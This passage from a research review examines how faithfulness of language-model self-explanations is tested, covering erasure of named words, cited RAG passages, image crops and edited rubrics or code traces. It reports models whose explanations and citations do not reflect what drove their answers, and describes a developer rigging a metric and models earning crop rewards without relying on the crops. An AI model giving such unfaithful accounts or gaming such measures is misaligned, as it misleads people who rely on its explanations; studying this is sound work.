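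Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two Llama 2-based models for the single most important word in a text, then masked it. On a sample of 1,000 tweets, this changed 12.4 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 13.4 per cent of the larger one's. To see how much masking one word could do, they also masked every word in turn and found the one with the largest effect. Masking that word changed 34.2 and 30.4 per cent of answers respectively, so masking the models' own choices changed fewer than half as many answers as masking the most influential word.

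Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the words that this search had found. Across three tasks, the share of answers that changed when the named words were erased rose from between 12 and 25 per cent to between 20 and 46 per cent. It increased in five of six combinations of model and task. Training on correct answers to the tasks brought little or no improvement, so the gain came from learning how words affect the model's own output.

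In more recent work, models edit the text instead of listing words. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models change a text as little as possible so that their own classification would flip. The rate of successful flips rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Both families date from 2024, so the trend is a reason to repeat the test on today's stronger models but is not evidence about them.

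In one version, the models had to identify the key evidence for their prediction and then edit it. The identified evidence is close to an intermediate label. This instruction lowered the rate of flips, while the edits became smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the instruction made the explanations look better without making them more faithful. Some of the decline in flips may be due to the smaller edits, which are less likely to flip an answer.

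A successful flip is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. In an example from a similar test by Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 70B was asked to make a negative review of a film about Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible. It rewrote nearly the whole review, calling the film a must-see. The new text was classified as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful. Any competent writer could have produced that flip without knowing which words led the model to its first answer.

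Erasure can also be applied to whatever an explanation did not credit. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) delete this material and ask the question again. They call an explanation unsound if it cites factors that had no influence, and incomplete if it omits factors that had some. Their method targets omissions. If an applicant's postcode affected a loan decision but the explanation mentioned only income, the model would have to decide again without the postcode. The choice of what to keep may still reflect the deleted information, as it may in models that select words first and predict from them alone.

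### Text with holes in it

The main objection to erasure is that deleting words leaves text unlike the model's training data, so a drop in confidence may be a reaction to the unusual text rather than to the loss of those words. Manna and Sett cite six papers on this problem, including one by Hase and colleagues from 2021. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which argues that existing tests do not suit self-explanations, notes that even removing a comma can change a language model's output.

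Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found direct evidence that unfamiliar text inflates the scores. They trained a classifier on one source of reviews and tested it on others. In many cases the scores went up, although they had expected explanations to become less faithful. The following table shows comprehensiveness for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, with DeepLift scoring the words.

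| Test reviews | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Single sentences about films | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Full film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The entire increase also appears when the deleted words are random. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random deletion. They also divide each drop by the drop for a blank input. If the model in the worked example gave its original prediction a probability of 0.30 on a blank review, the rationale's comprehensiveness would be 0.55 / (0.90 − 0.30) ≈ 0.92, meaning that deleting the rationale lowered the model's confidence almost as much as deleting the whole review would.

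Deletion can also make different texts identical. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, imagine two sentences that differ only in their last word, "good" or "bad". An explanation correctly names that word in each case. After deletion, the sentences are the same, so the model must give them the same answer. If that answer is positive, the explanation for the "good" sentence fails because the answer hasn't changed, while the explanation for the "bad" one passes. Ge and colleagues instead replace the named words with alternatives and look for a small change that flips the answer. This keeps the text whole, but the result also depends on the new words. Replacing "film" with "disaster" might flip the model's answer on a review even if "film" had contributed nothing.

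Another way to handle the gaps left by deleted words is to retrain the model after each round of deletion, as ROAR does (Hooker et al., 2019), so that gaps become normal input. But the test then measures the retrained model, which may have learned to use words that the original ignored. Masking random words in part of the training data from the start also makes gaps normal input, and it takes less compute. Neither method is possible for someone who can only send prompts to a company's model.

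Madsen and colleagues could only prompt the model, so they told it that the text might contain redactions. They also had it redact the text itself, reasoning that a model's own output cannot be unfamiliar to it. For Llama 2 70B, the results were nearly identical to those from automatic redaction. That is reassuring, although a model may be able to write a kind of text it has rarely had to classify.

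Soft erasure disturbs each word in proportion to its importance score instead of deleting it, which can change the conclusion. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, divided each faithfulness score by the score for random words, so that 1 means no better than chance. With ordinary deletion, comprehensiveness on French tasks was 1.51 for a French model and 1.06 for a multilingual one. With soft erasure, the scores were 1.095 and 1.099. The gap may have been an artefact of deletion, or soft erasure may be too weak to detect a real difference. Soft erasure also needs a numerical score for every word, which a list of important words doesn't provide.

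Because the scores depend on text that never occurs in normal use, a developer could raise them without changing the model's normal behaviour. Suppose deleting a poor rationale lowers the probability only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.85. The developer then adds a rule that sets the probability to 0.50 whenever words are missing. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.05 to 0.40, but the model's outputs for intact reviews stay the same. Deleting random words would expose this rule, because the probability would drop by the same amount. A rule that responded only to text without emotive words would be harder to detect.

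### Evidence that appears twice

Erasure can also miss real dependence. Suppose a student explains twice, in different words, that the molecules in ice are further apart. Either sentence is enough for the grader to award the two points for spacing. Deleting just one leaves the score at 5, so each appears to have no influence, but deleting both lowers it to 3.

Manna and Sett trace this kind of failure to the assumption that each word matters independently of the others. That assumption seems to fail often. For about two-thirds of the tweets that Doi and colleagues used, masking even the most influential word left the answer unchanged. Some of these tweets probably had several words expressing the same sentiment, and for others the model may have fallen back on its original answer.

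Testing whether a sentence is sufficient on its own can help identify duplicates. If deleting a sentence makes no difference but that sentence alone supports the full answer, it probably has a substitute elsewhere in the text. Deleting groups of sentences is more thorough, but the number of groups grows quickly. A text of 20 sentences has 190 pairs and more than a million groups of all sizes.

### Deletion never touches the label

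If the student mentions spacing only once, deleting that sentence and regrading the script lowers the score to 3, whether the grader adds up its rubric or ignores it. Erasure changes the input X and lets the label M change with it, so it measures the effect of X on the answer both directly and through M. A perfect result shows that the named evidence mattered, but the grader may not have used the rubric to set the score.

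Leaving the old label in place does not necessarily help. If the label quotes the deleted sentence, the model can still read the evidence there. The same problem arises when researchers remove a cited document.

In the experiment by Madsen and colleagues, the model listed its important words in a separate session, and the list was absent from the context in both classifications. The list therefore could not have influenced either answer, but it could still pass the test perfectly as a prediction of what the model would do.

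*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies the erasure test to the model's written explanation. The researchers ask the model to pick the five words in its explanation that mattered most to its answer. They then black out those words, leave the question intact and ask for an answer again, with "insufficient" as an option. Because the question is unchanged, a different answer is evidence about the explanation.

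## Tests on cited passages and image regions

Many AI systems point to their sources while they answer. A search assistant puts "[1]" at the end of a sentence to cite a passage, and a model that answers questions about photographs may crop and enlarge part of the image. Researchers can alter or replace the cited passage or cropped image while leaving the question and the rest of the input unchanged.

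### Correct citations and faithful citations

Most assistants that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds passages and a language model answers from them. The model usually writes the claim before the marker, as in "Heath Ledger plays the Joker [1]", so the marker cannot have affected the claim, only the text that follows. Researchers can still test whether the claim depended on passage 1, and whether the model cited the passage because of that dependence.

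Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model learned the answer in training. It writes "Berlin", then searches for a passage that agrees and cites one that gives Berlin as the capital. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong. If the model searches only for the word "Berlin", it may cite a passage about the city's nightlife, and the citation would then be incorrect as well.

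One proposal sets two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way. If someone adds irrelevant material elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the citation should still point to the same passage.

Their experiment tested the second condition on Command R+, a model built to answer with citations. The model answered real search questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and ran the model again.

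| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but never cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is common, but their rates cover only the 63 to 70 per cent of cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. The experiment also had no control condition, so it is unknown how often the model would have cited the altered passages anyway.

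### A repetition with a control

Khan and Bhuyan added that control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers copied four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences, pasted them at the end of a passage the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again with the passage it had cited still in place.

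In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

The control measures how often the model cites the passage without the pasted words:

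attributable rate = P(cites passage | words pasted) − P(cites passage | words not pasted)

For a passage that the model retrieved but did not cite, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model gives its original answer again because it always picked the most probable token.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited these passages in 100 per cent of cases without the pasted words and 79 to 90 per cent with them, so the high rate with the pasted words is not evidence of post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the attributable rate was 11 to 20 per cent. Wallat and colleagues also asked about the specific statement, so this problem doesn't necessarily affect their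 55 per cent, but they had no control to check this.

The next table gives the main measure, the attributable rate for retrieved but uncited passages. Other groups trained the search agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
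| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan say that roughly one in seven of the original model's citations on Wikipedia-based questions was unfaithful. That is about right for NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI was closer to one in eleven.

Training for correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant change was that R-Search got worse on the web pages. Khan and Bhuyan attribute this to the rewards, which don't depend on whether a citation names the passage that the model used. Their study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, which on NQ would mean halving the rate, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave all the agents the same five passages, although they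 normally run their own searches over several turns.

A citation that moves shows that the marker follows the wording of the passages, but it is weaker evidence about where the answer came from. In the Ledger case, the model may have taken the name from the article both times and then attached the marker to the closest match. A citation that stays put may also reflect only matching words, because the original passage often contains the most of them. One in seven is therefore not an estimate of how many claims were independent of their cited passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, which is that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the altered one because it does contain the pasted words.

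Researchers could test dependence more directly with Wallat and colleagues' first condition, by replacing Ledger's name in the cited article with another actor's and checking whether the answer changes. If the model still answered "Ledger" and cited the altered article, it must have got the name from somewhere else.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows pasted words. This might make citation markers more robust, but a model could avoid the penalty and still answer from memory.

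### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) searched the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the vectors it computes at each token) for what triggers a citation. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied hidden states from one run into the other and measured whether this made an opening bracket or a full stop more likely after the answer.

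The decision to cite relied heavily on matching names between the document and the question. Swapping the hidden state at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The hidden state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive, although later layers combined signals at that position. Amplifying the components involved by 20 per cent made the model supply more than 90 per cent of the citations it had previously left out, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct.

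This suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two overlap. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so it is also hard to tell whether the model matched names or properly checked the evidence. Testing it with a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would distinguish the two.

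### Swapping the enlarged crop

Some vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, can zoom in on part of a picture while they reason. The model writes the coordinates of a box, and a tool adds an enlarged crop of that area to the context before the model answers. The crop can therefore affect the answer, unlike a citation written after the sentence it supports.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether a model's answer depends on the image region it selects. They used DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that crop images while reasoning. They first let the model reason and choose its crop as usual. They then moved and resized the crop box at random until the area it shared with the original box was less than a tenth of the total area the two boxes covered. Finally, they replaced the original crop with the new one, kept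 the written reasoning unchanged and had the model answer.

For comparison, they kept the crop and had GPT-4o, another AI model, rewrite the reasoning so that every mention of the key detail pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows results on V* Bench, which asks about small objects in large pictures. The last row gives results for a model that Liu and colleagues trained with a new reward.

| Model | Accuracy before | Change with wrong crop | Change with corrupted text |
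|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.0% | −1.05 points | −13.09 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.4% | −1.64 points | −8.20 points |
| Trained with the new reward | 91.1% | −3.66 points | −17.80 points |

The falls of 1.05 and 1.64 points amount to two and three fewer correct answers, and neither is statistically significant. V* Bench has only 191 questions, so a small effect could go unnoticed. But the wrong crops also made no significant difference on HR-Bench, a larger set of very high-resolution pictures, where changes in average accuracy ranged from −0.75 to +0.12 points.

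The comparison with corrupted text is less informative than it looks, because the corrupted text supports a wrong answer, whereas a wrong crop usually just shows an irrelevant part of the picture. A closer match would be a crop edited to show the object in the wrong colour. The unchanged reasoning may also describe the original crop. If the model has already written that the cart is green, it can answer from that sentence whatever the new crop shows.

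### The full picture is still there

The model can see the original picture throughout, as in the coordinate test by Yan and colleagues, so it can still look at the right region there. The experiment therefore tests only whether the answer needs the crop when the model also has the full picture and the written reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o only the crops and asked it to answer the questions. It was right 59 per cent of the time with DeepEyes's crops and 41 per cent with Pixel-Reasoner's, far below those models' own accuracy. Many of the models' correct answers therefore probably relied on something outside the crop, most likely the full picture. The models might also have guessed from the answer options, or read the crops better than GPT-4o could.

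Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the crop with random noise and covering the relevant object within it. Neither change significantly affected DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner on V* Bench, but both left the full picture intact. To find out how much the models relied on the full picture, researchers would have to cover the object both there and in the crop. If accuracy then fell sharply, the models would be using the region without needing the crop. If accuracy barely changed, they would be answering from their written reasoning or from general expectations, such as that fire engines are red.

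### A reward for crops that contain the answer

Liu and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning used to train these models, which rewards a crop without checking whether it shows anything useful. A model can earn this reward with an arbitrary crop and work out the answer some other way. To test this, they trained models from the same starting point with different rewards. GPT-4o could answer 29 per cent of V* Bench questions from the crops alone when the model producing them had been rewarded only for correct answers and the right format. The figure was 8 per cent for a model trained with a reward that encouraged zooming in.

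Their remedy adds a bonus to the usual rewards:

total reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × sufficiency × minimality

Sufficiency is 1 if another vision-language model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Minimality is the average amount of image data in the crops across a group of attempts, divided by the amount in the attempt being scored. For example, if the average is 300 image tokens and one attempt uses 200, its minimality is 1.5, and its bonus is 0.75 if the crops are sufficient and zero otherwise. Without the minimality term, the model learned to select the entire picture as its crop, usually twice.

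The crops became much more informative, and GPT-4o could now answer 76 per cent of the questions from them. The model's dependence on the crops increased less. On V* Bench, a wrong crop lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 3.66 points, or seven questions, but replacing the crop with noise or covering the object had no significant effect. The average falls on HR-Bench were not significant either. The effect of corrupted text also grew, to 17.80 points, so the model did not simply shift its reliance from text to pictures.

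This gap is understandable because the bonus depends on whether a different model can use the crop. The model in training can earn the bonus by producing a good crop and then answering from the full picture.

### Whose umbrella is red?

A crop that affects an answer may push it in the wrong direction. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (October 2026) introduces CROSS-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. In its main example, a picture shows a boy with a blue umbrella and a woman with a red one, and the question is what colour the boy's umbrella is.

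The benchmark has three criteria. Utility requires that a close view of the boy's umbrella make the model more confident in "blue". Specificity requires that a close view of the woman's umbrella have no effect, even if the model correctly reads it as red, because the question is about the boy's umbrella. Ownership requires that the same view of the woman's umbrella make the model more confident in "red" when the question changes to her umbrella.

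A model that ignored every close view would fully meet the second criterion, so the benchmark also requires relevant evidence to help. The third criterion detects a model that uses close views to favour one answer regardless of the question. All three criteria use the probabilities of the candidate answers, so they can reveal effects too small to change the final choice.

The main measure of ownership is called transfer. For each problem, it compares how much the evidence raises the newly supported answer with how much it originally raised the first one:

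transfer = min(1, rise in new answer / original rise in first answer)

Suppose the view of the boy's umbrella raises the probability of "blue" from 0.50 to 0.70. After the question changes, the view of the woman's umbrella raises the probability of "red" from 0.30 to 0.43. Dividing this rise by the first one gives a transfer of 0.13 / 0.20 = 0.65. If "blue" is still at 0.54, the remaining rise of 0.04 gives a leakage of 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20. The benchmark averages these values over the problems where the original evidence raised the probability of the correct answer by more than one percentage point.

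The study also presents RIVET, an add-on that records whose umbrella each observation shows and weighs the evidence separately for each candidate answer. RIVET, the matched control in the table and the unconstrained version all receive the same evidence. The control is also similar in size to RIVET and has the same training, but it combines the evidence without regard to the candidate.

| System | Accuracy | Transfer (higher is better) | Leakage (lower is better) |
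|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 75.1% | 0.462 | 0.283 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 71.0% | 0.427 | 0.253 |
| Unconstrained version | 84.6% | 0.072 | 0.657 |
| Matched control | 84.3% | 0.512 | 0.286 |
| RIVET | 83.3% | 0.651 | 0.205 |

RIVET's transfer of 0.651 means that, on average, the newly supported answer gained about 65 per cent as much as the original one had, with gains above 100 per cent counted as 100. It is not the share of problems on which RIVET succeeded. The matched control averaged 51 per cent. The most accurate system had almost no transfer, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether evidence supports the right answer. In a related test, mixing up the records of who owned which umbrella lowered RIVET's accuracy on the full test set by only 0.3 points but cut its transfer to 0.296.

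Transfer is an imperfect measure of dependence because it compares the probability of "red" under the new question with its probability under the original one. If a model reads the new question and the full picture together, some of the rise may come from the question rather than from the close view. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* includes a second test that keeps the new question fixed and changes only the evidence. Relevant evidence helped RIVET and the matched control about equally, raising the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.229 and 0.225. Evidence about the wrong object or property raised it by 0.022 for RIVET and 0.063 for the control. This result supports RIVET's greater selectivity better than transfer does, because the question can't explain the difference. RIVET also had higher transfer on a separate set of 320 problems, 0.563 against 0.447, but that comparison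 was statistically inconclusive.

On this benchmark, extra visual evidence raised the probability of the correct answer by more than one percentage point on 386 of 707 problems for DeepEyes and 332 for Pixel-Reasoner. A test that only counts right and wrong answers would miss many of these increases. The pictures and questions differ from those in V* Bench, but the results add to the findings on crops by showing that both models can respond to such evidence.

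### Rewards for looking in the right place

Another approach is to reward a model when its attention falls on the region that matters. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu et al., 2026) computes a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the picture contributed to the answer through the written reasoning. The reward is the share of the map that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant region.

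After training, the share inside the box rose from 19.3 to 30.1 per cent. Similar training without the saliency reward reached 25.3 per cent, so the reward accounts for less than half of the increase. The increase shows that the map agrees better with human judgement, which is what the training rewarded, but not that the answer depends more on the boxed region. The maps performed well when the team tested them by deleting the highlighted parts of pictures, but that test used a model that had not been trained on the reward. Training against a measure can make it less reliable, because the model may learn to improve the map without changing what it relies on.

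Gong and colleagues report one test of whether the trained model's output depends on the box. They added noise either inside or outside the box and measured accuracy. The column headings in their table seem to be in the wrong order, since as printed, stronger noise inside the box does less harm than weaker noise. The following figures use the order in which stronger noise does more harm.

| Noise | Fall in accuracy, original model | Fall in accuracy, Saliency-R1 |
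|---|---|---|
| Weaker, inside the box | 10.0 points | 16.4 points |
| Weaker, outside the box | 6.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Stronger, inside the box | 20.3 points | 25.5 points |
| Stronger, outside the box | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |

On this reading, the trained model does depend more on the boxed region than the original model does. Gong and colleagues also claim that noise outside the box harmed the trained model less than it harmed the original, but the figures don't support this in either order. The extra dependence may have come from the rest of the training rather than the saliency reward, because they compared the trained model with the original and not with one trained the same way without that reward.

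*Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a related two-stage method. In the first stage, the model learns to direct most of its attention to boxed regions of the picture before it starts reasoning. An AI model, Gemini-3-Flash, drew the boxes after seeing the correct answers, so agreement with them is agreement with Gemini rather than with people. In the second stage, the researchers cover the boxed regions and find which words in the model's response become more or less probable. They then reward correct responses in which the model gives more attention to the picture at those words than at other words.

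The first stage raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 0.6 points, and the second raised it by another 2.1. The second stage uses an intervention only to choose the words at which attention earns a reward. The model gets no reward for depending more on the covered regions, so it could attend to the picture more without using it more.

The study also reports that "faithful use" of visual facts rose from 63.3 to 66.7 per cent. Gemini-3-Flash judged this by checking whether the model used its stated facts correctly and without later contradicting them. In this report's terms, this measures consistency. The DynaMath benchmark offers some behavioural evidence, because a model gets credit only if it solves all ten visual versions of a problem. The full method scored 26.8 per cent, against 24.2 per cent with the first stage alone. The higher score could reflect greater use of the picture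 or better mathematics.

Researchers could separate dependence from agreement by training two models that differ only in the attention reward, then testing both on one set of pictures with the boxed region covered and another with an equally large region covered elsewhere. If the reward increases dependence, the model trained with it should lose more accuracy than the model trained without it when the boxed region is covered, but not when the region elsewhere is covered.

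## Editing rubrics, checklists and traces whose consequences are known

Changing one rubric entry from true to false implies exactly one new score, which anyone can work out before running the model. This allows a more precise test than replacing an image crop with a random one, which doesn't imply any particular answer. Somov and colleagues chose four tasks that allow this kind of test. In each, a fixed rule C turns the label m into an answer C(m), for example by counting the true entries in a rubric.

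| Task | Label | Edit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | Rubric with 6 to 8 entries | Flip entries | 1,233 |
| Checking claims (AVeriTeC) | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 sub-questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| Checking statements against a table (TabFact) | Formal query on the table | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | Trace of the variables, line by line | Change a value | 788 |

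In one example of the code task, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace should contain y = 4 and the output should be 8. If the researchers change the trace to y = 7, the output should become 14. The code and the input stay in the context, so a model can ignore the trace and still output 8.

The team tested twelve open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. Each model first wrote its own label m and answer y. The researchers then substituted an edited label m*, and the model wrote a new answer y* directly after it. Two scores summarise the results:

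score before editing = share of cases where y = C(m)

strong score = share of cases where y = C(m) and y* = C(m*)

The score before editing measures only whether the answer is consistent with the model's own label, while the strong score also requires the answer to follow the edit. Subtracting the strong score from the score before editing gives the share of cases in which the answer matched the model's own label but not the edited one. Somov and colleagues also invoke the front-door criterion, a condition for estimating effects that pass through a mediator, but these scores are computed directly from the edits and don't rely on it.

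### A rubric corrected from four points to two

In one chemistry case, Qwen-3 8B graded a student's explanation of why removing each further electron from silicon takes more energy. The rubric had eight entries worth one point each. The model marked four of them true but gave a score of 6. When the researchers substituted the reference rubric, which had only two true entries, the model gave a score of 2.

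The new score matched the new rubric, so the edit worked, but the case fails the strong score because the old score did not match the old rubric. Somov and colleagues give the first rubric's total as 6, although the entries they print add up to 4. The earlier edit, in which the score went from 7 to 6, meets both conditions.

### How often the answer followed

The next table averages the scores of all twelve models. The gaps are calculated before rounding.

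| Task | Before editing | After editing | Strong score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| Claims | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| Tables | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
| Code | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

In their text, Somov and colleagues report a gap of about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks, which matches their results when the largest model is excluded.

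The gap on tables is misleadingly small because a gap can't be larger than the score before editing. Models often wrote a query that did not produce their own answer, so few cases were consistent before the edit. Dividing each gap by the score before editing gives the share of consistent cases that became inconsistent after the edit. That share is about 25 per cent for tables, 28 per cent for chemistry, 35 per cent for claims and 51 per cent for code.

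The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap on code: its output agreed with its own trace in 74 per cent of cases, but its strong score was only 16 per cent. Within the Qwen family, the gap on code rose from 13 points in the smallest model to 58 in the largest, though not at every step, while the gap on chemistry fell from 27 points to 13. Somov and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because a capable model can run a short program from the input alone, without looking at the trace, whereas it is hard to reach a chemistry score without adding up the rubric.

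### Planted errors and corrections

The researchers planted an error in a model's label if it was right and replaced the label with the reference version if it was wrong. Most models followed planted errors more often than corrections, especially on chemistry and tables. The balance was closest to even on the claims task. This is a problem for a teacher who edits a rubric to correct it.

It is less clear that the direction of the edit causes the difference. Planted errors go into cases that the model had got right, and corrections go into cases that it had got wrong, which are probably harder. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this kind of selection can matter. They gave GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value in each and checked whether the model reached the new answer. It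 did so in 50.7 per cent of all cases and 58.1 per cent of those it had originally solved, which implies about 43 per cent for the rest. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43 per cent of the 7.4-point gap between the two reported figures.

Pan and Pan edited the problem rather than the model's own label, so their numbers do not apply directly here. But a similar selection effect could produce some of the asymmetry even in a model that treats both kinds of edit alike. Corrections can also change more of the label at once. The correction in the silicon case changed two entries, while the planted error in the earlier example changed one.

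The asymmetry counts against the explanation that models fail to follow edits only because the new label contradicts the input. If that were so, they should follow corrections readily, since a correction makes the label match the input again. But if a model has misread a student's answer, the correction may contradict that reading. A fairer comparison would edit the same scripts in both directions and change the same number of entries each time.

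### Stronger instructions

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make models follow edited labels. The easiest was to tell the model that someone might have altered the label and that it should trust the label over the input. In the strongest wording, they told it to treat the label as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH".

The effect was uneven. With the strongest wording, Qwen-3 8B's strong score rose from 52 to 63 per cent on chemistry but fell from 31 to 21 per cent on claims. Llama-3.1 8B did the opposite, falling from 27 to 17 per cent on chemistry and rising from 26 to 35 per cent on claims. Somov and colleagues conclude that instructions help little, but some larger models improved considerably on claims, with Qwen-3 32B rising from 50 to 76 per cent and Llama-3.1 70B from 59 to 75. These two models could evidently follow an edited checklist, but without the warning they often relied on the evidence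 supplied with the claim instead.

Qwen3-235B's results on claims are harder to interpret. Under the strongest wording its accuracy fell to zero, although guessing between the two possible verdicts would be right about half the time. Most likely it stopped writing its verdict in the format the scoring program required. Its strong score on claims under the ordinary prompt was only 10 per cent, which may partly have the same cause.

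### Handing the rule to a tool

In another experiment, a tool produced the answer instead of the model. After the rubric, the model had to call the tool with a list such as [True, False, True], and the tool added up the points. Across eight models and four tasks, most gaps fell below 3 points. The exceptions included Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points) on chemistry, two small models that had trouble writing a correct tool call. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the gaps given for the ordinary setting don't match the main results. For Qwen-3 8B on claims, for example, the gap is 63 points in one and 41 in the other.

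Once a tool applies the rule, a mistake in the label makes the answer wrong too. Average accuracy fell from 49 to 28 per cent on tables, from 59 to 50 on claims and from 40 to 30 on code, and stayed about the same on chemistry. The drop on tables suggests that many correct answers in the ordinary setting did not come from the query, although some may have been lucky guesses between true and false.

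### Training on edited labels

The third remedy changed the model itself. For each edited label, Somov and colleagues paired an answer that followed the edit with one that kept the original answer, and trained two models to prefer the first. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ(β × [log r(followed) − log r(kept)])

Here r is an answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the original model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. The loss falls as the answer that follows the edit becomes more probable relative to the answer that ignores it.

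| Qwen-3 8B | Chemistry | Claims | Tables | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% → 30% | 63% → 92% | 46% → 79% | 46% → 59% |
| Score before editing | 63% → 86% | 72% → 93% | 28% → 33% | 55% → 60% |
| Strong score | 52% → 73% | 31% → 29% | 19% → 26% | 30% → 37% |

The training worked on the chemistry task. On the claims task, the model became far more accurate and agreed with its own checklist 93 per cent of the time, but it followed edits to the checklist no better than before. The gap between agreeing with the checklist and following edits widened from 41 points to 64. Checking only whether its verdicts matched its checklists would have suggested that it relied on them more. Llama-3.1 8B improved by at most 3 points on three of the tasks and rose from 22 to 34 per cent on code, though the code results varied widely between training runs.

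### Could not apply the rule, or did not use the label

A model that fails to follow an edited rubric may have added it up wrongly or bypassed it. Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is "largely computational", but they also say that capable models bypass the trace on the code task.

Results with the tool can't distinguish between these explanations, because the tool removes both problems at once. A model that adds badly and a model that ignores its rubric can both pass when they only have to copy the entries into a tool call. The low gaps show that the whole system's answer now depends on the label, much as it does in a concept bottleneck, but not why the model failed when it wrote the answer itself.

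The effect of model size is better evidence of whether the gap comes from inability or bypass. On chemistry, larger Qwen models generally had smaller gaps, as expected if the smaller ones were bad at counting. On code, the gap grew even as the models got better at predicting outputs, so the cause there is probably bypass rather than inability.

The wrong answers could help settle the question. If someone lowers a rubric from 7 points to 6, a score of 7 suggests bypass, whereas a score of 5 suggests a miscount. Researchers could also remove the student's text and have the model score the edited rubric alone. A model that succeeds at this but fails when the text is present can apply the rule.

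### When refusing an edit is reasonable

The function above gives y = 8, so a trace that gives y = 7 is false. A model that still answers 8 has followed the code over the trace when the two disagreed. In ordinary use they usually agree, and the model may then rely on the trace instead of working through the code. Rejecting a false trace therefore does not prove that a model ignores the labels it writes for itself.

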